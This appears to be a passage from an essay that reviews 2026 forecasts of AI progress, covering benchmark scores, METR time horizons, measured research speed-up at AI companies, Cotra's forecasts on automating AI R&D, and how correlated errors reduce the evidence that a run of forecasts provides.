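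The 20-hour question belongs to Manifold's collection of AI questions for 2026. By June, traders there also gave a 99% chance that AI would score at least 80% on FrontierMath's original problems, double the record as of December 2025. Cotra had expected roughly that score by the end of 2026.

All four questions in the table, and the survey's questions on revenue and uplift, stay open until 31 December 2026. The doubling-time and OpenAI-Proof questions could take longer to resolve, because Lifland may include models released in 2026 but not tested until 2027.

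### The speed-up of research

In the 2026 survey, the question about uplift is the most closely related to research automation and the hardest to answer. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain, which METR considered very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's progress since October 2025.

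Some well-informed people had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The whole confidence interval lies above Greenblatt's range, but the estimate includes acceleration from all causes.

Greenblatt's upper figure of 1.3 would be right if AI caused about 40% of the acceleration, assuming its effect multiplies with those of the other causes (1.9^0.4 ≈ 1.3). METR estimates AI's share at 80% but is very uncertain. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but the evidence against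 it is weaker than the gap between 1.3 and 1.9 suggests.

### Whether benchmark forecasts say anything about automation

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. The latter did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The AI Futures Project notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and gave a median date of 2030 for such machines, which it writes would naively mean that AI is roughly on track for 2030. The similar accuracy of the two groups is evidence against this inference.

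A correct benchmark forecast favours an early date for automation only if people who expect a late date would have predicted a different score. Many would have predicted the same score, because they doubt that benchmarks show much about real work. As an example, Epoch AI compares Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away, with Lifland, whose median was around 2031. If both give an 80% chance to the score that AI then achieves, the result is no reason to trust one more than the other.

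Evidence from real work is more useful for this disagreement. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By METR's measure, the best models had a horizon of about a working week. The agents' success rate varied by type of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 35% on those that involved launching them and 25% on those that required code for running models efficiently.

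At 80% success the gap is larger. Naam calculates that agents can do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR uses people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project well could be up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would be three or four times as long as Naam's.

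Agents have still improved at real work, however. In October OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than they had achieved in March on tasks half as long. At success rates in this range, the length of task they could do more than doubled in seven months. Someone relying only on benchmarks would have overestimated what agents could do at OpenAI but correctly concluded that they were improving quickly.

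METR's newer tests also suggest that scores on tasks with a clear right answer are a poor guide to research judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is a normal part of AI research, but METR's staff do it for a living, so their standard may have been high.

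In July 2026 METR tried another approach, comparing the cost of progress made by AI with that of progress made by people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up the NanoGPT "speedrun", a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people need about $2,500 of work for each 1%, but this is very uncertain.

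On the speedrun, the best models were cheaper than people for small improvements, but none was cheaper at budgets above about $3,300. On RE-Bench, AI had beaten the median expert by the end of 2025. The speedrun is harder because contestants have already found the easy improvements, as is often true in real research. Models released since July may do better.

Cotra made one of the few short-range forecasts of automation itself. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI R&D by the end of the year. Her test was whether the leading company could fire all its technical staff and still progress at more than 75% of its previous speed. Other forecasters told her that 10% seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 came out she thought it was about right again.

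No company will run this test, but the answer is probably "no", because people are still central to research at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, Cotra's 10% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01. A 1% forecast would have scored 0.0001, so the result can't show whether 10% was a wise estimate.

Cotra also gave odds of about 80% that at the end of 2026 AI would still be unable to write from scratch a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In September OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Cotra's forecast allowed AI to spend only about as much as it would cost to pay a person for the same work. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, which may have exceeded that limit, but the limit is hard to apply to a problem that people had failed to solve for decades.

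### How few separate tests there are

The forecasts for 2026 mostly underestimated progress. Cotra in January, the LEAP panel and Think Fast all underestimated how fast time horizons would grow, and the Metaculus forecasters expected OpenAI to report a High rating years later than it did. The 2025 forecasts were more mixed. Respondents to AI Digest's survey underestimated revenue but were close on most benchmarks, while the AI 2027 scenario overestimated the overall pace of progress. People who were surprised by fast progress may be more likely to write about it, as Cotra did, than people whose forecasts were roughly right.

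These forecasts look like a long record, but many of them depend on the same events. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect a model's general ability. If *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence about a forecaster's general bias as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 1.7. The real correlation is unknown, and it may be lower, since respondents were too high on one benchmark and too low on others.

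The questions about OpenAI's ratings all depended on one company's decisions. The horizon forecasts by Cotra, LEAP and Manifold's traders all used METR's measurements, so one unusually good model, or one change to METR's tasks, could make them all look wrong.
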